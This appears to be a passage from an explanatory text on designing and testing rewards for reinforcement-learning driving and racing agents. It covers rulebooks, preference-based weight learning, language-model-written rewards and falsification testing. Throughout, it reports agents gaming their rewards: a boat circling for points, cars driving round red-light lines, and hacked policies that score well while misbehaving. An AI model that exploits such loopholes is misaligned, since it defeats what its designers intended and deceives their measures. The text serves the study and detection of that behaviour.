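They also propose expressing every term in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth a hypothetical $18 an hour, saving a minute is worth 30 cents and would justify an added risk of death of at most 1 in 39 million. Other terms are harder to price. Breaking a traffic law may lead to a fine, days in court or prison time for the driver, and it also uses police and court resources.

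### Ranking goals instead of adding them

Another approach is to rank the goals, so that no amount of progress or comfort can make up for a collision. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method that the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. Each rule is a function $r(x)$ that measures how badly an outcome $x$ violates it, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of such rules in order of priority. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule $r'$:

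$$r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; r'(x) < r'(y) \text{ for some } r' \text{ ranked above } r$$

When every rule has its own rank, this is a lexicographic order. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letters of two words matter only if their first letters are the same.

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car that is too close to stop. The oncoming lane is empty, but a solid line separates it from the car's lane. The car can stay in its lane and hit the cyclist at 3 metres per second, or cross the line and drive 30 metres on the wrong side without hitting anyone. A weighted sum that subtracts 100 points for a collision and 4 for each metre over the line gives −100 for staying and −120 for crossing, so the car hits the cyclist. Raising the collision penalty to 1,000 points would correct this case, but the car would still hit the cyclist if avoiding the collision required a 300-metre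 crossing. A rulebook that ranks harm to people above lane markings makes the car cross the line, however long the crossing is.

If the car has room to pass the cyclist within its own lane, but only 40 centimetres away, it can avoid a collision either by staying in the lane or by crossing the line. A clearance rule favours crossing, while a lane-marking rule favours staying in the lane. A rulebook may leave these two rules unranked against each other, in which case either choice is acceptable and the developers decide. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings with a car passing a stationary vehicle. The car stayed in its lane and passed too close when lane keeping ranked higher, and crossed the lane boundary when clearance did.

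Rulebooks do not label any outcome as infeasible, because a car that cannot avoid a crash still has to choose the least bad outcome. In another test, the planner of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second received false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane, even though the impact would be harder.

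Many people would object to a car that chose a more severe crash to avoid blame. Censi and colleagues argue that public debate and regulation, rather than engineers, should decide how cars prioritize safety and liability. The only priority they treat as beyond dispute is that human safety comes first. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and the company estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

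### When the top goal decides everything

A strict ranking can leave the lower goals with no influence. If the top rule is to minimise the chance of a collision, two options will almost never have exactly the same risk, so a difference of one in a billion settles the choice and progress never counts. As Abouelazm and colleagues note, a car's risk rises as soon as it starts moving, so the best plan under such a ranking is to stay parked. Knox and colleagues found the opposite fault.

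One reply is to write rules that a car can satisfy completely. nuTonomy's clearance rule, for a car that passes an obstacle at a distance $l$, is

$$\kappa = \max(0,\; C_0 - l)$$

where $C_0$ is the required clearance. If $C_0$ is 1.5 metres, passing at 1.6 metres and passing at 3 metres both score zero, and lower-ranked rules choose between them.

Learning agents can use a similar cut-off. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains a separate agent for each goal and combines them by thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. Let $Q_i(a)$ be the expected return on goal $i$ after action $a$, and $\tau_i$ the level that counts as good enough. Starting with all available actions, the method keeps at each rank only

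$$A_i = \big\{a \in A_{i-1} : Q_i(a) \ge \min\big(\tau_i,\; \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}} Q_i(a')\big)\big\}$$

The agent first keeps every action that is safe enough, then uses the next goal to choose among them. If no action is safe enough, it keeps only the safest.

Abouelazm and colleagues object that designers have to tune these thresholds by hand, and that a strict order cannot give two goals equal importance. They recommend rulebooks as an alternative without thresholds. Rulebooks allow equal ranks, and designers can merge equally ranked rules into a weighted sum. But nuTonomy's clearance rule includes a threshold, so someone still has to choose a number. A clearance in metres is at least easier for regulators and the public to discuss than a weight in points.

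More recent work keeps the ranking but applies it less strictly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) discards an action only when another surviving action effectively dominates it, then uses lower-ranked goals to choose among the actions that remain. A lower-ranked goal cannot reverse a comparison that a higher-ranked one has settled. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) scales each goal's reward from zero to one and derives weights from the goals' ranks. Every goal then keeps some influence, but a large enough gain in progress can again outweigh a loss of safety.

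The ranking may need to change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark built on rulebooks, starts from an initial ranking and a set of human judgements about which behaviour is better. Its algorithm tries swapping the priorities of each pair of rule groups, makes the swap that most improves agreement with those judgements, and repeats until no swap helps. The adjusted rankings matched human judgements significantly more often than the initial one.

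### A driver trained on 1.6 billion kilometres

The largest recent experiment used a weighted sum again. In Gigaflow, a simulator from Apple, agents learn by self-play, driving among copies of themselves. One policy drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues rewarded it for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, and staying centred in its lane and aligned with it. They penalised it for running red lights or stop signs and for exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

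The researchers gave each simulated driver its own random weights instead of looking for one correct set. Each driver could observe its weights, so a single policy learned many styles of driving, from cautious to reckless. After training, the researchers could choose a style by setting the weights. The policy was trained without any human driving data, and it beat the previous best results on CARLA, nuPlan and a third benchmark, Waymax.

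With weights that put safety first, the driving policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. That is over three times the average distance between police-reported crashes in the United States, but the policy shared the simulated road only with cautious copies of itself.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce this work on a map of Tartu in Estonia. They published their reward, so we can apply the crash-rate check to it. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. At the strictest setting, the penalty for a collision at $v$ metres per second is $1 + 0.1v$ points. At 50 km/h, that is 2.4 points, or the reward for about 660 metres of driving. If we ignore the smaller terms, a car that crashes every 0.7 kilometres therefore scores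 more by driving than by parking. The reward fails the check about as badly as those that Knox and colleagues examined.

Yet the better of the two trained policies collided with vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA about as rarely as Gigaflow's. The check measures which crash rates a reward tolerates, and a skilled agent may crash far less often because most crashes gain it nothing. Data from the training runs support this, since cars with a very low penalty for hitting the road edge hit it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of its maximum made no difference. The size of the penalty matters when taking a risk helps a car make progress. At 50 km/h, a car would gain from a gamble to reach one extra waypoint at any crash risk below about 10%, ignoring the later rewards it would lose by crashing.

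The policies were much worse at obeying traffic law. On one set of CARLA routes they scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The reward penalised a car for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove round it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the rest arose because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Gigaflow used a very similar penalty and had very few violations, so the loophole in the reward does not fully explain the behaviour.

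The reward had no term for stopping at stop signs, and the cars generally stopped only if another vehicle was coming. In 14% of the 117 violations that the researchers watched, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. In a separate test, two cars approached a junction, one on the main road and one facing a stop line. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning which had priority. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, and hiding the stop lines changed which car gave way in only one of 63 cases.

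The policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it usually steered behind them, but in 15% of cases it drove across in front of them.

Sisask and colleagues could close the red-light loophole by also penalising cars for driving through the junction on red. Giving way is harder, because they have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line. *SHRED* (2026) still uses self-play alone but gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different rewards. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) argue that pure self-play can produce conventions that work among the agents but are incompatible with human drivers. They consider extensive reward engineering a brittle and laborious remedy, so they add a small amount of human driving data instead.

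## Tuning rewards by hand, learning them from preferences, and generating them with language models

Most designers still design rewards by trial and error. They write a formula, train an agent, watch what it does, change a weight or a term, and train again. This practice extends well beyond the driving projects that Knox and colleagues examined. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

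### Rewards that fit only one algorithm

To study the effects of this process, Booth and colleagues used a small task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. It can eat only when it is not thirsty. The aim is to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

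They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. Then they changed the discount factor, ranked the rewards again, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, so a reward's rank under one barely predicted its rank under the other. With one reward, agents stayed fed for 5,000 to 20,000 steps over all of training at 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8.

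Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Across four algorithms and 107 rewards, the highest correlation between any two algorithms' rankings of the rewards was 0.25. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because each combination had only ten training runs. But the largest differences remained when Booth and colleagues repeated those comparisons with many more runs.

An engineer who reuses a published reward with a different discount factor or algorithm may get a much worse agent. Racing rewards carry this risk because GT Sophy's progress reward, for example, favours speed only because of the discount factor and episode length used with it.

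### Experts who described the wrong task

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. They computed the best policy for each reward directly, so poor training could not cause a failure. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards had a best policy that matched the real aim. This fell to 47% when food and water were in opposite corners, so 53% of the experts had failed to describe the task.

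The main cause was that experts judged each state on its own and forgot that rewards add up. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for neither. This ranks the states reasonably, but the best policy under it is to drink forever and never eat.

A rough calculation shows why. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, food and water are nine steps apart. Suppose the agent reaches the food without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, and walks back thirsty. It earns 2.7 points on the way there and 10 at the food, then loses 9 on the way back, which averages 0.13 points a step. An agent that stays at the water is thirsty about one step in ten and averages 0.17. The trip's real average would be even lower, because the agent would get thirsty before reaching the food about 60% of the time.

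Many experts also abandoned good rewards. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert discarded a reward that scored 138,092 and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. Nearly all of them added shaping terms, although every available algorithm could learn from the task's basic aim alone.

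Most of the participants were students, and they had only an hour, so a professional racing team would probably fail less often. But a racing reward has more weights and more aims than this task, which had four weights and one aim.

### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

Engineers can check a reward before training anything on it. A person compares pairs of trajectories, which are recordings of what an agent did, and the engineers count how often the reward ranks each pair the same way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

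$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. The score is again Kendall's tau, which, without ties, is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements.

Their example has a car that can drive safely, stay parked, crash, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing. The reward gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash, so the gamble is worth 9 − 5 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above parking, whereas a person would probably rather stay parked. The four options make six pairs, and the reward and the person agree on all but one of them:

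$$\sigma = \frac{5-1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

If the designer doubles the crash penalty to 100 points, the gamble is worth −1 and the coefficient rises to 1. But a car that crashed on one trip in twenty would still score 4.5 and beat a parked one. No pair in the set covers that case, so the perfect coefficient does not reveal the problem. Muslimani and colleagues recommend comparing trajectories with clearly different behaviour. They also warn that the coefficient can mislead if the person's stated preferences do not reflect their real beliefs.

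The coefficient has a practical advantage over comparing reward formulas. If all the trajectories start from the same distribution of states, adding a potential-based bonus to the reward does not change the coefficient, at least when the trajectories are infinitely long.

### Eleven practitioners and a lunar lander

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people write rewards. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad. One of the researchers, acting as the expert whose preferences the reward should capture, had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Participants watched 15 of these pairs and could change the weights as often as they liked. All saw the return their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

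The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights. Agents from the group that saw the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other group. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported a lower workload, 2.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.1.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Four of the five participants without the coefficient produced agents that never landed on the pad, while the fifth participant's agent landed on it 99% of the time. With the coefficient, three participants had success rates of 99% or more, and the other three had 60%, 17% and 0%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but replacing one or two participants could have changed it a great deal.

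A high coefficient did not guarantee a good agent either, because a reward can rank finished attempts correctly without teaching an agent to produce good ones. One participant's weights scored 0.68 but produced an agent that never landed on the pad, while another's scored 0.62 and produced one that always did. The participant with the 17% success rate had a coefficient of 0.73 and had set every weight to zero except the one for a safe landing. That reward gives an untrained agent no guidance during the descent and has no term for landing on the pad.

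The coefficient also didn't save much labour. Participants who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Someone also had to compare the clips first, so some of the judgement a designer would have used to set the weights went into labelling instead.

### Learning the weights from preferences

A training algorithm could look for the weights with the highest coefficient, but the coefficient only counts agreements. A small change in a weight usually leaves every ranking as it was, so the algorithm cannot tell which direction is better. Muslimani and colleagues replace the count with a smooth curve and call the result Soft-TAC:

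$$\tilde\sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)\big]$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two trajectories under the current reward. The label $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. As $\alpha$ grows, the formula approaches the original coefficient for pairs without ties.

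Cross-entropy, the usual method, responds much more strongly than Soft-TAC to badly wrong rankings. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the reward puts a pair in the wrong order by 3 points. The gradient with respect to the return difference then has magnitude 0.95 under cross-entropy and 0.01 under Soft-TAC. Labels that strongly contradict the current reward therefore have almost no effect under Soft-TAC. This helps when those labels are mistakes, but it would do harm if they were correct and recorded something rare, such as a dangerous move that the reward scores highly.

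Muslimani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, wrong labels do not change which reward is best under Soft-TAC as long as each label is more likely right than wrong. The proof applies as $\alpha$ grows without limit, but the experiments used an $\alpha$ of 1.

The researchers tested the method on the Sarthe circuit in Gran Turismo 7, starting with speed. They derived 1,429 preferences from 56 trajectories by the game's built-in drivers, always preferring the trajectory with the shorter lap time. The method had only one weight to learn, the one on course progress. The table gives averages over all 552 cars in the game.

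| Reward | Progress weight | Best lap | Cars that failed to finish a lap in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |

The other weights stayed fixed, so multiplying the progress weight by seven has the same effect on the best policy as dividing every penalty by seven. The preferences were based only on lap time, and the three published measures for this test do not include time off the track. The faster agent may therefore have left the track more often.

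For driving style, experts ranked videos from most aggressive to most timid, which produced 118 preferences. Soft-TAC then learned weights for overtaking and collisions, both 0.5 by default. From the aggressive preferences, it learned an overtaking weight of 2.7 and a collision penalty near zero. From the timid ones, it learned no reward for overtaking and a collision penalty of 2.4.

The aggressive agent tried to overtake far more often than the timid one and finished higher, but it also hit more cars and spent more time off the track. Compared with the default agent, it collided and left the track more, without a significant gain in overtaking attempts or final position. The timid agent drove more cleanly than the default and finished lower. The researchers chose which saved policies to test by how strongly each showed the intended style. They did this for every method, so the comparison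 between methods is fair, but the absolute differences in style probably look larger than they would in an average policy.

Learning two of the reward weights removed the need to search for them by hand, but people still chose which two to learn, fixed all the others, and decided that aggression means more contact and more time off the track.

### The stated reward as evidence

A designer's reward formula, like their preferences, is evidence of what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that an agent should treat its stated reward as a clue to the intended one, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

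Their method starts from a model of the designer. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the stated weights, $w$ a guess at the intended weights, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature totals, such as metres gained or seconds on grass, that an agent produces in the training environment when it optimises $\tilde{w}$. Designers are more likely to choose weights that lead to behaviour they like:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)$$

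A larger $\beta$ means more trust in the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each guess $w$ given the stated weights. If a feature never occurs in the training environment, its weight has no effect on behaviour there, so the stated reward provides no evidence about what that weight should be.

For example, suppose a team writes a reward for a dry circuit and puts no weight on standing water. Taken literally, this reward makes water irrelevant. Under inverse reward design, weights of −10, 0 and 10 might be equally likely. These average to zero, so a planner maximising expected reward would drive through a puddle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent plan for the worst plausible weight, so it drives around the puddle.

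They tested this on grid maps in which the designer had planned for dirt and grass but not for lava. Agents that took the reward literally often crossed the lava, while agents that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it in the simplest version of the test. The latter agents did less well when a classifier first sorted each square into a known type of terrain, because it could label lava as the target.

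The same caution makes the agent avoid good surprises, so it would steer round a strip of new, grippier tarmac just as it would the puddle. The method also assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of features the agent can represent, and that designers' mistakes follow a simple pattern.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) spells out another assumption, that the stated reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment. The Hungry Thirsty study partly supports this. Most experts' rewards worked in the easy layout and many of those failed in the hard one, which is consistent with inverse reward design. But 17% failed even in the easy layout, so those rewards would be misleading evidence.

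Later work tries to get better evidence from designers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets them write a separate reward for each environment and combines the results. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments that would expose faults in the current reward, so the designer can revise it. In one such environment, the reward led the autonomous car to crash on a nearly empty road with two human-driven cars, a test case that a designer would probably have skipped if choosing cases by how hard they look.

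### A language model writes the reward

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, handed the writing of the formula to a language model. They told it to produce an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Each round of their system has five steps:

1. The language model, GPT-4o, writes ten reward functions as code, each a weighted sum of simpler terms. It has a list of the variables that the game provides but not the game's own code.
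2. A filter keeps the five rewards with the highest Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, based on the preferences collected so far.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains one agent on each of these rewards, for a fifth of GT Sophy's usual training time.
4. GPT-4.1, a model that can interpret images as well as text, compares the agents in pairs. It describes 15-second clips of both, using video and data from the game, and a language model then picks a winner from the descriptions.
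5. A person watches the winning agent and comments on its driving. The comments go back to the language model along with the reward's code and training data.

After four rounds, they trained agents on the final reward for the full training time. They ran the whole process ten times and tested the agents in four-lap races at Lago Maggiore, where each agent started last behind 19 of the game's built-in drivers. An agent that spent too long in contact with other cars or off the course counted as finishing last, wherever it placed.

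They also tested two simpler versions, one that wrote and trained a single reward per round and another that replaced the person's comments with a language model's.

| Result | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agents within the conduct limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Agents that placed higher than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
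| Best agent's average distance to the leader | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy averaged 318 metres from the leader, and an expert human player averaged 549. The full system could therefore beat a reward that specialists had refined over years, but it did so in only three of ten runs. A few written comments per run raised the number of acceptable agents from three to ten. One of the researchers, who knew both the game and the method, wrote the comments, so a newcomer's might have helped less.

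The system also produced an agent that raced in reverse and one that drifted as much as possible, each from a single run and a one-sentence description. Ma and colleagues judged both agents by watching them and do not say how close to optimal the agents were.

### How good was the judge?

Ten people familiar with the game compared some of the same pairs of agents using only video. They agreed with one another 79% of the time. The automatic judge agreed with them 74% of the time when it had both video and game data, 71% with game data alone and 63% with video alone. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time. With both inputs, the judge agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with each other, but mostly because it had the game data. Far stronger models have appeared since, and they may well do better from video.

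The alignment filter probably contributed little. Ma and colleagues found that the filter needed about 100 preferences to predict comfortably above chance which rewards would produce the better agents. Each round produced ten, so it had at most 30 when it made its last selection. The advantage over writing one reward per round more likely came from training five agents and keeping the best.

The generated rewards were also similar to one another. All 200 that Ma and colleagues analysed included terms for progress, collisions and track limits. When they retuned the weights, nearly all the rewards could match the best one's scoring almost perfectly. So the rewards differed mainly in their weights, which the language model had set without any special procedure. But retuning did not always fix a poor reward. In one of two trials, the retrained agent placed higher but collided more.

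### Decisions the system inherited

The conduct limits in these tests came from GT Sophy. Ma and colleagues trained five copies of it and set the limits at the longest contact time and the longest time off course among them, so all five pass. GT Sophy's behaviour depends on collision terms that people wrote and revised by hand. So although the new system was trained without a hand-written reward, its standard of good conduct came from an agent trained with one. A team working on a new game would have to set those limits itself. Contact time also doesn't account for which driver was at fault.

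The learning algorithm and its discount factor also came from GT Sophy. Booth and colleagues found that a reward's success depends strongly on such settings, so the language model's task was easier than it would have been with an untested algorithm. The researchers also made sure that the game's variables had clear names and comments before giving them to the model.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods of this kind on simulated robots. It tests 30 design choices from published systems and new proposals, and finds that only four clearly help. Two of these are simple steps: keeping the best saved version of each policy, and summarising the feedback before passing it to the language model.

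High scores did not always mean good behaviour. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

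Such a force is hard to see on video. The two raters' judgements of whether a task was complete correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score for simple tabletop tasks, but at only 0.36 for tasks that involved assisting a patient. An automatic judge working from the same images would probably miss the same things. The researchers found, only when they watched the clips, that the automatic judge had scored some in which the camera angle hid the outcome.

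## Testing whether a trained agent does what was intended

A high return shows that an agent is good at collecting its reward, but the reward may still be the wrong one. An agent that exploits a loophole also gets a high return, often a higher one than an agent that behaves as intended. The boat in CoastRunners outscored human players by about 20% without finishing the course.

Testing on new tracks can expose an agent that has memorised the old ones, but it will not expose an agent that exploits a flaw in the reward if the test score is still the training reward. An agent that has learned to cut chicanes will cut the new ones too and score well. Engineers therefore need at least one measure that is not part of the reward, usually called a held-out measure. In the highway-merge task, average speed rose when the agent parked cars on the ramp, so a plot of the reward during training would have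 shown only progress, while a plot of commute times would have shown the fault.

### Test measures are proxies too

Ma and colleagues trained Gran Turismo agents on rewards written by a language model and needed held-out measures to evaluate them. An agent can finish well by driving unfairly, so finishing position was not enough. Developers usually ask human experts to judge the sportsmanship of an agent they mean to release, but Ma and colleagues wanted something they could compute for many agents. Earlier racing studies had used the time a car spends in contact with others. Ma and colleagues also counted time off the course, because contact time missed agents that gained an unfair advantage by taking illegal short cuts.

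The improved pair of measures still has gaps. Measured by contact time, rubbing doors for two seconds is 20 times worse than a tenth-of-a-second hit that puts a rival in the wall. The sampling of races could also hide misconduct. Ma and colleagues ran 100 races per agent, because the game's built-in drivers behave differently each time, and kept only the middle half by performance. This is reasonable for comparing typical pace, but it discards the races most likely to contain rare misconduct. An agent that caused a pile-up in one race out of ten, and finished badly each time, could pass with none of those races counted.

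### Choosing which GT Sophy to race

Sony AI had to test many versions of GT Sophy, because training never settled on a single policy. The agent kept exploring and learning from random samples of its experience, so its skills drifted even after its lap times had stopped improving. A later policy might be slightly better at passing from an opponent's slipstream but slightly worse in the chicane. In one plot by Wurman and colleagues, the success rate on a slipstream test was still rising and falling after more than 1,000 epochs of training, each of 6,000 updates.

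The team saved policies at regular intervals and narrowed them down in five stages:

1. Each saved policy drove a race against other AI agents. The team filtered the policies by measures such as lap time and number of collisions.
2. The remaining policies went through a fixed set of scenarios that tested lap speed and important skills, such as starting and using the slipstream. The team combined the scores in one ranked spreadsheet.
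3. A committee reviewed the spreadsheet, plots and videos, and picked a few policies that seemed the most competitive and best behaved.
4. Those policies raced one another in a round-robin tournament, scored like the real event and also on collisions. The committee then chose the ones most likely to beat the humans with few penalties.
5. Test drivers at Polyphony Digital raced against the finalists, and their opinions counted in the final decision.

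Repeated testing matters because choosing the best of many policies also selects for luck. Suppose 100 saved policies all average five collisions per race, and the team tests each one over ten races. By chance, the best will appear to average only about 3.4, but it will still average five in new races. GT Sophy's finalists had to do well in several separate tests, which makes it harder for a lucky policy to win.

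The last stage could also reveal faults that races between agents could not. GT Sophy can perceive cars behind it as clearly as cars in front, while a human has to use mirrors or look round. Wurman and colleagues reason that it did not deliberately exploit blind spots, because it had never practised against opponents that had them. But an agent could still drive where a human cannot see it, and a tournament between copies of GT Sophy would not reveal this. It was also human players who reported the ruthless driving shortly before the July 2021 event.

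After the official race at Sarthe in October, the team held a friendly rematch in which GT Sophy kept its special starting policy throughout, instead of switching to a slightly more competitive one. The results were similar, which is weak evidence, from a single race, that the extra competitiveness the committee had selected for made little difference.

### Searching for failures automatically

Predefined test scenarios cover only situations that somebody thought of. In falsification, a program searches for conditions that make the agent break a written requirement. Engineers often write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about how measured quantities change over time.

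Take a rule that a car may run wide but must be back on the track within two seconds. Let $m(t)$ be the car's margin in metres at time $t$, positive when the whole car is inside the track edge and negative when part of it is outside. The rule for a run is

$$\varphi = \square_{[0,T]}\,\lozenge_{[0,2]}\,(m > 0)$$

The square means "at every moment from 0 to $T$", and the diamond means "at some moment in the next two seconds". A run either satisfies the rule or breaks it, but the search also needs to know how close a run came to breaking it. A robustness score provides this by replacing "every" with a minimum and "some" with a maximum:

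$$\rho = \min_{t\in[0,T]}\;\max_{t'\in[t,\,t+2]} m(t')$$

The table shows two invented runs through a corner, with the margin recorded once a second.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry track | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Damp track | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

For each second from 0 to 4, take the largest margin in that second and the next two. On the dry track this gives 1.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.1. The smallest of these is 0.2, so the car satisfied the rule with 20 centimetres to spare. On the damp track the smallest is −0.1, so the car broke the rule.

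The search program varies conditions such as grip, entry speed and the line an opponent takes, runs the simulation, and favours changes that lower the score. If slightly less grip takes the score from 0.2 to 0.05, the program tries less grip still. A negative score marks a failure that the engineers can replay. Even if the search finds no failures, the agent may still fail under conditions that the program did not try or the simulator cannot reproduce.

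The requirement can also be misspecified. A car that gains time by leaving the track for 1.9 seconds at every chicane satisfies this one. An automated search would report no violation, however long it ran, because the requirement does not forbid gaining an advantage by leaving the track.

Falsification may also return a failure so unlikely that nobody would redesign the agent to prevent it, such as a complete loss of grip at the moment two opponents brake. Adaptive stress testing looks instead for the most likely failure. A second program, the tester, chooses a disturbance $x_t$ at every step, such as an opponent braking early or an error in a sensor reading. It tries to solve

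$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{subject to the agent failing}$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the probability of that disturbance in ordinary driving. The tester is often a reinforcement learning agent itself. At each step it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as its reward. If the run ends without a failure, it pays a large penalty, which is smaller the closer the agent came to failing.

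Suppose an opponent's braking points are normally distributed, and the tester has found two ways to cause a collision. The opponent can brake four standard deviations early at one corner, or one standard deviation early at four corners in a row. Leaving out the terms they share, the log-probabilities are $-\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4^2 = -8$ and $4\cdot(-\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1^2) = -2$. Four small errors are therefore about 400 times as likely as one large one ($e^6 \approx 403$), so engineers should first fix the failure that the small errors cause.

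The ranking is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. If the model of the opponent is based on other AI agents, it may understate how often humans brake early. The tester can also exploit its own reward. If any collision counts as a failure, the easiest way to produce one may be to steer an opponent into the car under test. Engineers then have to define which collisions are the tested car's fault, and Sony AI's early collision penalties failed because of the same problem.

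GT Sophy's training at Sarthe used failures in a simpler way. Whenever a policy lost control during an evaluation, the system recorded the state shortly beforehand and used it as a starting point for further training. This gave the agent more practice in the situations it handled worst, but only those where it had already lost control by chance.

### Recognising a hacked policy

Each of these tests needs a measure or rule that captures the fault. Pan and colleagues asked whether a detector could spot a reward-hacking policy without knowing the true reward. In their task, Polynomaly, the detector gets a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not outstanding, and must decide whether an unknown policy is acceptable or problematic.

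Their baseline detectors measure how differently the two policies act. They run the unknown policy, stop at regular intervals, and compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in that situation. One of the distances they used is the Hellinger distance, which for separate actions $a$ is

$$H(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \Big(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\Big)^2$$

Suppose the trusted policy in the COVID task would keep restrictions as they are with probability 0.9 and raise them with probability 0.1, while the unknown policy has those probabilities reversed. The distance between the policies is then 0.4, on a scale from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap. The detector uses either the average distance over the run or the difference between the largest and smallest distances.

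The table gives the chance that a detector rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. The last column, calculated from the published policy counts, gives the number of pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy that each percentage is based on.

| Task and fault in the reward | Average Jensen-Shannon distance | Average Hellinger distance | Range of Hellinger distance | Pairs |
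|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weight | 81% | 81% | 76% | 21 |
| Merge, speed measured in one place | 75% | 75% | 57% | 63 |
| Merge, average speed for commute time | 53% | 55% | 71% | 112 |
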